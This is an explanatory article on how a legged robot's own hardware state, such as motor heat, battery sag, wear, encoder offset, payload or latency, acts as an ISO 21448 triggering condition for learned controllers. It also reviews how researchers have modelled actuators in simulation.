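# How a robot's own hardware state makes learned controllers fail: heat, battery, wear, sensor drift, payload and latency

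## How a learned robot controller works and what a triggering condition is

A learned robot controller, which roboticists call a policy, is a neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into movement commands many times a second. Engineers train the network rather than writing its rules by hand. They train it in simulation or on recordings of good behaviour until its commands make a particular body walk, run or handle objects.

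A robot's hardware state is the condition of its body and electronics at a given moment. It changes when motors heat up, the battery drains, its voltage drops under load, gears wear, sensors lose their calibration, someone attaches a payload, or commands reach the motors some milliseconds late. A policy can fail when the hardware state moves away from the conditions it was trained on, even though every part still meets its specifications. Automated driving systems can also be dangerous without being broken. ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), addresses this problem and calls whatever sets off such a failure a triggering condition.

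### One control step, from sensor to torque

Most research on learned walking uses four-legged robots with three motors per leg, at the hip, thigh and calf. The Unitree Go2, a commercial model used in many papers, has this layout. The controller in *Towards Dynamic Quadrupedal Gaits* (2025) commands the Go2's twelve joints together.

A control step starts with the sensors. Encoders give the angle and speed of each joint. An inertial measurement unit in the trunk gives the turning rate and the direction of gravity relative to the body. The robot cannot measure its forward speed directly (*Learning Highly Dynamic Skills Transition for Quadruped Jumping Through Constrained Space*, 2026), so the policy either does without it or takes it from a state estimator. *Dynamic Adaptive Legged Locomotion Policy* (2025) uses a Kalman filter as the estimator, running 500 times a second on a Go2.

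Software then stacks the readings into a list of numbers called the observation vector. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) describe one with 48 entries for the quadrupeds at ETH Zurich: three for the body's velocity, three for its turning rate, three for the direction of gravity, three for the user's speed and turning commands, twelve joint angles, twelve joint speeds, and the policy's twelve outputs from the previous step. According to *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), including the previous outputs lets the policy learn how its actions change what happens next. None of the 48 numbers is a temperature, a voltage or a load, so changes inside the motors and battery affect this policy's input only through how the joints and body move.

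The policy maps the observation to twelve outputs. The network is small by current standards; the one in *Racing a Wheeled Quadruped* (2026) has three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. Its outputs are usually joint angles, not torques. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, software multiplies each output by 0.2 and adds the joint's angle in a fixed standing pose to get a target angle. The policy runs about 50 times a second, the rate that *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses in simulation and on a real Go2. Policies for robot arms can run slower. The one in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) issues a new hand pose ten times a second, while the arm receives new joint torques 500 times a second.

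Between two policy steps a faster loop, the joint controller, turns the target angles into torque. On the ETH robots it runs at 400 Hz, so each policy output stays in force for eight torque updates. On the wheeled version of the Go2 the manufacturer's firmware does this work. Nearly all of these controllers use the proportional-derivative (PD) law:

τ = Kp (q̂ − q) + Kd (v̂ − v)

Here τ is the torque at the joint, q̂ the target angle, q the measured angle, v̂ the target speed and v the measured speed. Kp, the proportional gain or stiffness, sets how much torque the controller applies for each radian of error. Kd, the derivative gain or damping, sets how strongly it resists a speed error. For leg joints the target speed is normally zero, so the second term becomes −Kd v. In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) describe the result as a virtual spring and damper attached to the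 target angle. Published gains for the Go2 include Kp = 30 and Kd = 0.65 in *Towards Dynamic Quadrupedal Gaits*, and Kp = 40 and Kd = 1 in *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control*.

Like a spring, the joint controller produces a holding torque only when the joint is away from its target. If a knee needs 10 N·m to hold the robot up and Kp is 40 N·m per radian, the joint comes to rest a quarter of a radian, about 14 degrees, from its target. A policy that walks well therefore commands angles beyond those the leg should reach. The size of this margin depends on the robot's weight and the torque the motors actually deliver, and it is fixed during training.

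The motor drive divides the requested torque by the gear ratio and the motor constant, the torque per ampere, to get a current. At the hip of Tytan, one of the ETH quadrupeds, the gear ratio is 5.6 and the motor constant 0.59 N·m per ampere, so 10 A gives about 33 N·m at the joint before losses. An inner loop then adjusts the voltage until the measured current matches the request. When Bjelonic and colleagues tested this loop on a single drive, it lagged by at most 5 degrees of phase up to 25 Hz, the fastest oscillation that a 50 Hz policy can command. They conclude that the drive is close to an ideal source of torque within that range. The motor was spinning freely, and they powered it from four car batteries in series because that supply behaves like a perfect voltage source. The test therefore doesn't show how the drive performs on a weak battery.

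Joint torque is also limited. The simulated Go2-W in *LocoWM* (2026) has a limit of 23.5 N·m per joint and a Kp of 50, so a stationary joint reaches the limit at a position error of 0.47 radians. Past that point, a more extreme target produces no extra torque. On real hardware, the limit varies with battery voltage and with any protective limits the drive enforces.

### How training fixes assumptions about the body

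Engineers train most walking policies by reinforcement learning in simulation. A physics simulator runs many copies of the robot in parallel. At each step, the policy acts and the simulator returns a reward. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's neural network to raise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted. Bjelonic and colleagues need only four reward terms: one for following the commanded speed, and penalties for energy use, collisions and hard foot landings.

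Every quantity that describes the robot in this process, including its masses, joint friction, torque limits and delays, is a number somebody entered into a model, and the policy becomes good at moving that model. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) explains that the usual simulator assumes the torque in the PD law appears at the joint instantly, whereas the real joint has rotor inertia, friction and small disturbances in the motor current. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* simplifies more drastically. It trains with no torque limit, because clipping the torque made learning worse, so the limit exists only on the real arm. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a 2025 survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, adds that a policy can score highly in simulation by exploiting errors in the model.

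The other common route is imitation, in which the network learns to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. No simulator need be involved, and it is tempting to think that the problem goes away. It does not, because the recorded actions already contain the body. Solving the PD law for the target angle, with a target speed of zero, gives

q̂ = q + (τ + Kd v) / Kp

The target that a demonstration records depends on the torque the motion needed and on the gains of the controller that produced it. To isolate the effect of the gains, Bronars and colleagues recorded simulated demonstrations as torques at 500 Hz and converted them into target angles for a grid of gain settings, so that the same motion had different action labels. Policies trained on the different label sets succeeded at clearly different rates, and those with soft, heavily damped gains did best. The researchers also examined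 DROID and several other large public collections of robot recordings and found that the exact gains are rarely reported. Their experiment did not vary wear or load, but because the target depends on torque too, the labels also reflect any extra torque the arm needed on the day of recording because of cold grease or a heavier gripper.

Roboticists call the difference between how a robot behaves in simulation and on hardware the sim-to-real gap. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish two gaps that this term tends to blur. The "reality gap" is the mismatch between the simulated and real worlds, which they express as the expected divergence between what happens next in each, given the same state and action. The "performance gap" is the absolute difference between a particular policy's expected reward in simulation and in reality. The practical aim is to close the performance gap, which does not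 require a perfect simulator because a robust policy can tolerate a good deal of mismatch.

One common technique is domain randomization, in which engineers vary the simulator's parameters from one training run to the next so that the policy has to cope with different masses, frictions, delays and levels of sensor noise. For example, *LocoWM* adds random noise of up to 0.01 to each joint angle that the policy receives. A policy's training range is the set of hardware states it has encountered through randomization or in its data. According to *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025), overly broad ranges produce cautious policies that underperform on the actual robot.

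System identification instead fits the simulator to measurements from one real robot. Bjelonic and colleagues hang a quadruped in the air, swing its legs over a range of frequencies for about 20 seconds and record the joint angles. They then replay the same target angles in 4,096 simulated copies with different parameters, and an evolutionary search looks for the set that minimises the mean squared difference between simulated and recorded angles. For a twelve-joint robot the search covers 49 parameters: inertia, damping, friction and an angle offset for each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot. With the fitted model they trained walking policies without needing to randomize the robot's dynamics. The method requires that temperature have only a mild effect during data collection, and they acknowledge that temperature and ageing shift the fitted values afterwards, so the model describes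 the robot as it was when the data were collected.

### The cause-and-effect model of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers electronic systems in series-production road vehicles, from emergency interventions to full self-driving, where safety depends on situational awareness derived from complex sensors and algorithms. A walking robot is outside that scope. The standard's terms are still useful for describing one, but using them doesn't imply compliance.

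The vocabulary is useful because two standards cover different causes of dangerous behaviour. ISO 26262, on functional safety, deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems, where a defect makes the system deviate from its intended function. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), deals with systems that behave dangerously without such faults, because their specification has a gap or their technology has a limit. Its introduction singles out machine learning as an area where these problems are relevant.

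The model is a causal chain, which one example can illustrate in full. Suppose a quadruped of about 50 kg is on an inspection round and climbs a steel staircase with its battery nearly empty. Its policy was trained in a simulator where every joint always had its full rated torque.

In ISO's sense, a *scenario* is a sequence of scenes linked in time, with their goals and events. In this example, the robot reaches the stairs, starts up them and nears the landing. A *triggering condition* is a specific condition of the scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. Here it is the low battery, whose voltage drops further as the climb draws current. Counting the machine's own state as part of a scenario needs an argument, though ISO's notes on the word "scene" do allow for aspects of the vehicle itself, such as tyre pressure. A note to the definition of a triggering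 condition also allows for several conditions that build up gradually, which fits a draining battery better than a sudden event does.

A triggering condition has an effect only if it activates a *functional insufficiency*, which ISO divides into two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the designers asked for. In the example, nobody required the robot to climb on a low battery, so nobody trained it for that. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability. ISO's examples include limited actuation, which covers the motors' reduced torque at low voltage. The staircase example depends on both kinds, since a policy trained for weak motors might have climbed more slowly, and a motor with torque to spare would have hidden the gap in training. ISO uses the term *multiple-point functional insufficiency* for one that is dangerous only in combination with insufficiencies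 of other elements.

When the insufficiency is in one element of the system, that element produces an *output insufficiency*. The policy sends the rear knees target angles with a margin that would hold the body up at full torque, but the knees now deliver less torque, and the hind legs sink. An output insufficiency, alone or together with others, contributes to *hazardous behaviour*, a term ISO applies to the whole vehicle. The robot's hazardous behaviour is falling backwards down the stairs.

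*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023), a proposal to refine the ISO model for systems that contain AI, points out that a momentary error is often harmless because harder braking a moment later can make up for it, but nothing can make up for the same error sustained over many steps. Likewise, a policy that acts 50 times a second can recover when one leg gives way briefly, but is much less likely to recover if every step of the climb falls short.

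ISO 26262 defines *harm* as physical injury or damage to people's health. The fall of a 50 kg robot down a staircase is a *hazard*, a potential source of harm. It becomes a *hazardous event* when it occurs in conditions that can lead to harm, for example with a technician on the steps below. Even then, the technician may avoid injury by stepping aside. On an empty staircase, the same fall leads only to a repair bill.

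Nothing in this chain is a fault in the ISO 26262 sense, because the battery is low but not defective and the motors meet their specification. If a battery cell had failed internally and lowered the voltage by the same amount, the legs would have sunk in the same way, but the event would have fallen under ISO 26262.

ISO calls a condition a *potential* triggering condition until someone has established that it can bring about the reaction in question, and it uses *potential* functional insufficiency in the same way. For the robot on the stairs, establishing that a low battery is a triggering condition would take a trial, or a simulation there is good reason to trust, in which the low battery makes the robot fall under this policy. A data sheet showing that torque falls with voltage would not be enough.

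## When a change in the robot's own hardware counts as a triggering condition

The usual examples of triggering conditions come from outside the machine. In the one that ISO 21448 gives with its definition, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. A low battery, a hot motor or a worn gear is a different sort of thing, and engineers can reasonably disagree about whether it deserves the same name. The name has practical consequences, because it influences which team looks for the problem and whether they respond by replacing a part or by changing the controller. The case for using it runs like this:

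1. A triggering condition is a condition of a scenario.
2. The state of the robot's own hardware is part of the scenario.
3. The hardware is still within its specification, so no fault has occurred.
4. The policy behaves hazardously in this state because the state lay outside its training range, or because the policy has no way of perceiving it.

If all four hold, the hardware state is a triggering condition and the policy's weakness is the functional insufficiency that it activates.

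### Telling the trigger from the weakness

The opening statement comes almost directly from ISO's definition, but it is not obvious how to apply it to a robot's body. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a view for bends. The radar detects a slower car ahead on a curved road late, so the system brakes late and the cars collide. The narrow view is the insufficiency, and the slower car on the bend is the triggering condition.

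When a robot with hot, weakened motors reaches a staircase, the motors seem to correspond to the narrow radar, because limited actuation counts as a performance insufficiency. The stairs seem to correspond to the slower car. On this reading, the state of the robot's own hardware is never a triggering condition.

The comparison fails because the radar's field of view is the same on every drive, whereas the motors were cool twenty minutes ago. The design determines how torque falls as temperature rises, and training determines how the policy responds. Those two properties are the insufficiencies. The motors' temperature at the foot of the stairs is specific to this climb, just as the slower car is specific to that bend. The stairs can be part of the trigger too, since Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe a triggering condition as a combination of scenario conditions, such as an object in the road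 together with the bad weather that hides it.

### Whether the trigger can lie inside the machine

Many people take triggering conditions to be external only. Ansys' *Safety of the Intended Function (SOTIF)*, a documentation page for a safety-analysis tool, applies the term to "all external conditions (mostly operational and environmental)" that lead to a limitation or a failure. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) similarly describes functional safety as concerned with malfunctioning components inside the vehicle, while SOTIF also has an outward-facing scope that covers how well the vehicle perceives its surroundings and decides what to do.

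Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, analysed how a driverless vehicle might come too close to a pedestrian. Because ISO defines a triggering condition as part of a scenario, they placed it in the "vehicle in its environment" block of their control diagram. The insufficiency it activates can be anywhere in the diagram. They then concentrated on external events.

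The 2022 edition of the standard doesn't require such a narrow reading. Its note that a scene, and so a scenario, can include aspects of the vehicle such as tyre pressure also mentions failures of parts of the system. The operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is specified to work, also covers the system's own condition, including its computing and sensing capabilities. Ansys based its documentation on the superseded edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), whose definition of a scene has no such note about the vehicle.

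Even so, the 2019 edition directed engineers to examine the vehicle's own hardware. Its clause on sensors and actuators lists categories to analyse for "triggering events", the term it used then. The list includes weather, glare and electromagnetic interference, but also accuracy, range, response time, durability and, for actuators, "authority capability", roughly how much the actuator can do. One of the clause's examples is a misaligned sensor. Elsewhere, the edition lists analysis of system ageing as one method for deriving tests. In a robot, response time corresponds to latency, durability to wear, and authority to the torque that remains when a motor is hot or the battery is low.

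The list shows that the drafters expected the analysis to cover the hardware, but it doesn't establish that a worn part is itself a trigger. Accuracy and durability are properties of a part rather than conditions of a scenario, and the clause states only that the categories can cause triggering events.

Published analyses go further by counting the vehicle's own condition as a possible trigger. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), written for the US road safety regulator, applies the 2019 edition to a generic highway driving system, without driving or simulation. Its 59 triggering events arising from limits of the system include a trailer missing from the vehicle's model of its own size. They also include mechanical problems such as worn tyres, which make the vehicle respond differently than its path planner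 expects and can leave it partway between two lanes. A robot with loose joints or an undeclared load has much the same problem. Graubohm and colleagues focus on external events but still count a dirty vehicle among their 18 triggering conditions.

The 2022 definitions therefore allow hardware states to be part of a scenario. But if a scene can also include failed parts, being part of the scene cannot distinguish a hot motor from a broken one. That distinction has to depend on the claim that no fault has occurred in the hot motor.

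### Who decides what is within specification

ISO 21448 excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, so whether a hardware change counts as a triggering condition or a fault depends on the limits set for that hardware. Suppose the maker of a knee gearbox allows up to one degree of backlash, the free play between motor and joint, and a policy begins to stumble at 0.6 degrees. At 0.7 degrees the gearbox still meets its specification, so the stumbling comes from a functional insufficiency. If the robot's builder then learns of the problem and writes a limit of 0.5 degrees into the maintenance manual, the same gearbox becomes defective.

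According to the introduction to ISO 21448, one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, meaning faults that come from the design rather than from random breakage. The standard treats them separately because the remedies differ and because ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe.

ISO also counts derived requirements as part of the specification, even if a company files them under another name. These include requirements that follow from the assumptions of other elements. A training range looks like such a requirement. If a policy was trained with at most 0.5 degrees of backlash, the people who deployed it assumed the joint would be no looser than that. If nobody wrote that assumption down, the specification has a gap.

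A gearbox that is out of tolerance is defective in the ordinary sense, but this is not obviously a fault under ISO 26262, which deals with electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 allows for performance insufficiencies in "elements of other technologies", so mechanical wear fits there more easily than the division between the two standards suggests.

Analysts have to decide which causes belong to functional safety and which to SOTIF. Graubohm and colleagues began with 103 ways in which the vehicle could endanger a pedestrian and kept 55, mainly discarding those that came from faults in control units or communication networks. Becker and colleagues suggest analyzing all causes together, then assigning those that involve an electronic failure to functional safety and those that involve misuse or a limitation without such a failure to SOTIF. This seems the better procedure for robots, because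 a disputed case stays on the list whichever team handles it.

### What the policy contributes

The last statement in the argument combines two explanations that call for different remedies. When a state lies outside the training range, the policy is extrapolating, and training on that state may help. When the policy cannot detect a state, it can fail well inside the training range. For example, a policy trained with both strong and weak knees, but with no input that indicates which it has now, has to use one way of walking for both. That gait may demand too little of strong knees and too much of weak ones, and adding still weaker knees to the training would make the compromise worse.

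Neither explanation guarantees a failure. A policy may climb well on knees weaker than any in its training, in which case the weakness activated no insufficiency. If the remaining torque is too small for any controller to climb with, the insufficiency lies in the motors or in the decision to send the robot up the stairs.

### A test for sorting cases

In *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Wan (2025) finds no mature way to identify triggering conditions systematically. The procedure below is for the easier task of sorting states that somebody has already thought of. It follows from the argument above and is not part of any standard.

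1. Compare each part, and each assembly of parts, with its written limits. If one is outside them, treat the state as a fault.
2. Ask whether a person brought the state about by using the robot in a way its maker did not intend. If so, it is misuse, which can still be a triggering condition.
3. Repeat the task with the same policy in the same surroundings, restoring only the hardware state to normal. If the hazardous behaviour goes away, the state was at least part of the triggering condition.
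4. Keep the hardware state and change the controller, for example by including the state in training. If the hazardous behaviour goes away, the old policy was insufficient. If it persists, suspect the hardware's capability or the task.

Comparing the hardware's state with written limits fails when no limits exist or when a fault is hard to see. A partly demagnetised motor, for example, can look much like a warm one from outside. Restoring the normal state is easy for a battery but hard for a worn gear, because a new gear changes friction and alignment as well as backlash. Three falls in twenty climbs when a robot is hot and one in twenty when it is cool are weak evidence that heat causes falls. When two conditions cause a fall together, removing either prevents it, so the test identifies both as causes but doesn't show which is cheaper to fix. A failed attempt at retraining doesn't prove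 that no controller could cope.

### Five hard cases

A motor just below its cut-off temperature is within its limits, and nobody has misused it. If the robot falls on the stairs when its motors are that hot but reliably climbs them when they are cool, the temperature is a triggering condition. This is the clearest case, but it no longer holds once a motor reaches the cut-off temperature.

A walking robot can collapse when a thermal shutdown cuts power to a leg, even though the shutdown worked as designed and no part failed. An example in ISO's 2019 edition helps classify this kind of fall. It describes an emergency braking system with a deliberate cap on how hard it can brake. The hazard analysis treats the cap as intended behaviour, and only a failure to implement it properly belongs to functional safety. By the same reasoning, a correct thermal shutdown is intended behaviour, and the robot's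 fall is a SOTIF problem.

The weakness is mostly in the specification. ISO uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle enters to reduce risk when it cannot complete a trip, and compares it with the "safe state" of ISO 26262. Cutting motor power may well put a wheeled robot on level ground in such a state, but a legged robot needs torque to stand, so it falls when the power is cut. Retraining the policy cannot make the robot stand without power, though a policy given the temperature as an input might learn to avoid the temperature limit.

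A functional safety engineer could reasonably object that choosing the wrong safe state is an error in the safety concept and so their responsibility. Two related cases are easier to classify. If a broken temperature sensor had shut down a cool motor, the event would be a fault. If someone burned a hand on the motor housing, the injury would generally fall outside ISO 21448, which excludes heat hazards unless the intended function directly causes them.

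When gearbox backlash grows within tolerance, there is no specific moment when it begins to matter. ISO's definition covers this case because it allows for conditions that develop gradually. The practical problem is that the gearbox slowly moves outside the range used in training, and no event prompts anyone to repeat the tests.

Whether **an encoder offset after a knock** counts as a fault depends on what the limits apply to. Suppose the knock shifts the encoder on its mount by three degrees. The encoder still measures its own rotation as accurately as its data sheet requires, but the joint now reports the wrong angle. This is why the sorting test covers assemblies. If the robot has a calibration tolerance of one degree per joint, the offset is a fault. If nobody set a tolerance, the offset breaks no written limit, and the gap is in the specification. The 2019 edition's example of a misaligned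 sensor supports treating such cases under SOTIF. The force of the knock is weak evidence of a fault, because three degrees of slow drift would mislead the policy just as much.

**A payload above the rating** is misuse, which ISO defines as use in a way the manufacturer did not intend. ISO treats reasonably foreseeable direct misuse as a potential triggering condition because it can itself cause hazardous behaviour. Carrying somewhat more than the rated load is surely foreseeable. ISO gives the similar example of a driver who activates an automated system outside the conditions in the user manual. That is misuse whether or not the vehicle could have prevented it, so overloading a robot is misuse even if the robot cannot measure its load.

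The user is not the only one responsible, however. The 2019 edition considers automated parking with a large object sticking out of the open boot, and suggests allowing automatic parking only when the boot is closed. A robot could similarly refuse to walk until it has checked its load while standing. ISO does not count deliberate alterations of the system, such as permanently bolting a heavy arm to the trunk, as misuse. Carrying a load below the rating but heavier than any in training is not misuse either, because the user stayed within the rating. In that case, the maker rated the robot for loads its policy had not been trained on.

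### Fast and slow states, observed and hidden states

How quickly a state changes, and whether anything on the robot measures it, affect what engineers can do about it. The typical pattern is roughly this:

| Hardware state | Typical time over which it changes | Measurement on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | milliseconds | possible if the software records timestamps |
| Voltage sag | a fraction of a second | usually, at the battery |
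| Payload | seconds, then constant | often none |
| Motor temperature | minutes | usually, in the motor or its drive |
| Encoder offset | an instant after a knock, or months | often none |
| Backlash and friction | weeks to years | usually none |

A slow state stays nearly constant during one task, so engineers can measure it beforehand and a simulator can hold it fixed for a whole training episode. It is also the hardest kind to call a trigger. Two years of wear bring a robot closer to the limit of what its policy can handle, and one steep staircase then pushes it past that limit. An investigator who looks only at the last few seconds will blame the stairs. A fast state looks normal in a check before departure, and a log that records voltage once a second can miss the dip that made a knee give way. Slow and fast changes also combine, since a battery's voltage falls slowly over an hour and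 drops further each time the motors draw current.

Hidden hardware states may not count as triggering conditions under Czarnecki and Kuwajima's criterion, which requires a condition to affect the system's input, such as its sensor readings or maps. For a car that relies on a camera, they class road friction as irrelevant to the input, although it helps determine whether poor braking causes harm. A hot motor looks similar, because a typical walking policy doesn't receive motor temperature as an input.

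But a walking policy does receive joint angles, and heat can change those. The knee in the earlier example holds the robot up with 10 N·m and rests 0.25 radians from its target. If heat leaves the motor delivering only 80% of the torque that the joint controller requests, the controller must request 12.5 N·m to hold the same load. With the same gain, the joint sinks until it is about 0.31 radians from the target. The policy receives this 3.6-degree change through the encoder. The weak motor therefore meets Czarnecki and Kuwajima's condition, at least once the joint has begun to sink.

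The policy still cannot determine why the joint sank. With a healthy motor, a payload that raises the required torque to 12.5 N·m produces exactly the same angle as overheating does. The right response depends on the cause, because an overloaded robot can push harder for a while only if its motors are cool. Movement can help separate the two causes, because extra mass also makes the body harder to accelerate.

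An encoder offset is even harder to notice. The joint controller acts on the encoder reading, so it moves the leg until the reading is 0.25 radians from the target, as on a healthy robot. The reported angle therefore looks normal, but the true angle is wrong by the size of the offset. The offset has to be detected from other evidence, such as a slight tilt of the trunk.

A hardware state can be hidden from the policy alone or from the whole robot. Many robots measure motor temperature and battery voltage without passing them to the policy. Engineers can add these measurements to the policy's inputs and train with them, or have separate software slow the robot down when a value approaches its limit. Robots usually don't measure backlash, so the controller must infer it from recent motion or a technician must find it by inspection.

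## What legged locomotion taught about modelling actuators in simulation

How badly a hot motor or a low battery affects a policy depends partly on the motors used in its training, which are usually simulated. Engineers learned much of what they know about simulating motors from walking robots, where a small torque error at the wrong moment can cause a fall. Since 2018, several groups have trained policies with different models of the same actuator (a motor with its gears, drive electronics and control loops) and compared the results on hardware.

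### Why the leg gets a different torque from the one requested

The PD law gives the torque that the joint controller requests. Some of that torque never reaches the leg, and the rest arrives late. Leaving springs aside, and rearranging the joint model that Bjelonic and colleagues fit to their robots, the torque on the leg is roughly

τ_leg(t) = τ(t − T) − N²J a − d v − τ_f sign(v)

Here τ is the requested torque, T the delay before it takes effect, N the gear ratio, J the inertia of the motor's rotor, and v and a the speed and acceleration of the joint. The damping d causes a loss that grows with speed, and τ_f is the part of friction that does not grow with speed. The requested torque also stops growing once the motor reaches its limit.

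A rotor behind a gear ratio N turns N times as fast as the joint. If J is the rotor's inertia and v is the joint's speed, the rotor's kinetic energy is ½J(Nv)², which equals ½(N²J)v². The rotor therefore adds N²J to the inertia at the joint, which engineers call the reflected rotor inertia, or armature. *Booster Lab* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) calculates it from this formula for the joints of the Booster T1, a humanoid robot, and enters it in the simulator.

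At the hip of Tytan, where the gear ratio is 5.6, the rotor and gears add 0.0165 kg·m² to the joint's inertia, as much as a half-kilogram weight 18 cm from the axis. If the joint goes from 7.5 rad/s in one direction to 7.5 rad/s in the other within 50 ms, accelerating this inertia takes about 5 N·m that never reaches the leg. The rotor's contribution grows with the square of the gear ratio, so a ratio of 50 would multiply the rotor's inertia by 2,500 instead of 31.

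Friction also depends on the gearbox. Bjelonic and colleagues fitted a damping of about 5 N·m per rad/s to ANYmal, a commercial quadruped with high gear ratios, and 0.17 to one hip joint of Tytan. At 3 rad/s, damping would use up about 15 N·m on ANYmal and 0.5 N·m on Tytan. ANYmal's joints are also series-elastic actuators, which have a spring between the gears and the leg. Torque reaches the leg only through the spring, so the motor has to wind it up before the torque changes, and a large change takes longer than a small one.

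Together these effects limit a joint's bandwidth, or how fast it can follow its target. With Tytan's walking gains and a half-kilogram weight on the hip drive, the response begins to fall off near 4.35 Hz, and at 10 Hz the joint moves only about a fifth as far as commanded. The load is part of the reason, but the rotor and gears also add inertia. They lower the joint's natural frequency, √(Kp/I)/(2π) for a total inertia I, from about 5.7 Hz to about 4.9 Hz.

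An ideal simulated motor delivers exactly the torque requested, and a policy can learn to exploit this modelling error. The usual example is a policy that steadies a leg by reversing its target at nearly every step, which works in simulation because torque appears instantly and at full strength. On hardware, each correction arrives late and weakened, often after the leg has already changed direction, so it can amplify the oscillation it was meant to damp.

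### What researchers learned between 2018 and 2023

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, encountered this problem with the Minitaur, a small quadruped from Ghost Robotics whose eight motors drive the legs without gears. The position controller built into their simulator, Bullet, resembled the PD law. But it solved for a torque that would meet its target at the end of the time step, whereas a real PD controller reacts to the error it has just measured. With large gains, the simulated motors could stay stable while the real ones oscillated.

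They replaced the built-in controller with the equations of a DC motor:

τ = Kt I, with I = (V_pwm − Kt v) / R

Kt is the torque constant, I is now the current, R is the winding resistance, and V_pwm is the voltage the drive applies, which is the PD output multiplied by the battery voltage. The product Kt v is the back-EMF, the voltage a spinning motor generates against its supply.

This model still overestimated the motor's torque. The real Minitaur often sank to the ground or could not lift its feet under a controller that worked in simulation. In a real motor, torque levels off as the current rises, so Tan and colleagues replaced the proportional law with a curve made of straight segments. The simulated motor then matched a real one when following a sine wave. They also added a delay to the simulated sensor readings. Policies trained this way trotted and galloped on the robot with no further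 training. It is unclear how much the motor model contributed, because the researchers also varied the simulator's parameters, pushed the simulated robot and gave the policy fewer inputs.

Motors without gears are comparatively easy to describe with equations. The joints of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, are harder, because a command passes through a PD controller, a second controller that turns torque into current, a drive that turns current into voltage, a gearbox and a spring. An earlier analytical model of such a joint needed nearly a hundred parameters. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) instead trained a neural network, now called an actuator network, to model the whole chain.

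The network predicts a joint's torque from the joint's position error (the commanded angle minus the actual one) and speed, each taken now, 10 ms ago and 20 ms ago. It has three hidden layers of 32 units each. The past readings make up for internal states that no sensor measures, such as the speed of the motor behind the spring. They must cover a period longer than the communication delays and mechanical response time combined, but including too many makes overfitting more likely.

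The researchers gathered data by having a simple controller move the feet along sine-wave paths of 5 to 10 cm at 1 to 25 Hz, so that they kept touching and leaving the ground, while disturbing the robot by hand. Encoders on either side of each spring measured the torque that the network had to reproduce. Recording all twelve joints at 400 Hz gave over a million samples in less than four minutes. On recordings held back from training, the network's average error was 0.740 N·m, compared with 3.55 N·m for an ideal actuator with instant response and no delay. On data recorded later, while learned walking policies drove the robot, the network's error was 0.966 N·m and the ideal actuator's was 5.74 N·m.

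Hwangbo and colleagues then trained walking policies in three simulators that differed only in the actuator model. The policy trained with the ideal actuator fell before completing a step, its limbs shaking violently. So did the one trained with an analytical model that the researchers had tuned for more than a week. The policy trained with the actuator network walked for five minutes under changing joystick commands and pushes without failing. In a 30-second test its average speed error was 0.143 m/s, against 0.231 m/s for the best existing controller on the same robot, and it used less torque. Another policy ran at 1.5 m/s, 25% faster than ANYmal's previous record, and a separate one got the robot back on its feet from all nine fallen poses that the researchers tried.

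The three-way comparison is good evidence that a poor actuator model can ruin a policy, because everything else in training stayed the same. It is weaker evidence on whether neural networks model actuators better than equations do, since the equations that did worse were tuned by hand.

Actuator networks have a weakness of their own, which appeared when researchers asked for more athletic movement. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, trained ANYmal to jump over gaps and climb onto boxes. At the joints' top speed their network still allowed high torque. No brushless motor can deliver that, because back-EMF uses up most of the supply voltage when the motor spins fast. Rudin and colleagues therefore clipped the torque to a limit that falls in a straight line with speed:

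τ_max(v) = τ₀ − k|v|

The error probably comes from extrapolation. A network learns how torque depends on position error and speed only for the combinations in its recordings. If large errors at low speed always produced large torques, and no recording combined a large error with top speed, the network will probably predict a large torque there too. An equation that includes back-EMF predicts less torque at high speed, even without recordings of fast joints. Reinforcement learning makes such gaps more dangerous, because a task like jumping rewards the policy for finding the conditions in which the simulated motor is strongest.

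The clipped model instead underestimated the motors' torque. The real motors could exceed its limit, and Rudin and colleagues say this is why they measured higher torques on the robot than in simulation. Underestimating torque was safer than overestimating it here, since the policies still crossed a 0.6 m gap and climbed a 0.55 m box on hardware.

An actuator network also needs torque measurements at the joints, which many robots lack. HRP-5P, a Japanese humanoid 182 cm tall that weighs 105 kg, is one of them. Its drives often fail to reach the current that the controller requests. Singh, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback*, suspect mainly back-EMF, and name battery voltage, cable resistance, changes in load and badly tuned current control as other possible causes. They did not model these separately. They degraded the simulated motors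 with a single term:

τ_applied = τ_PD − k v

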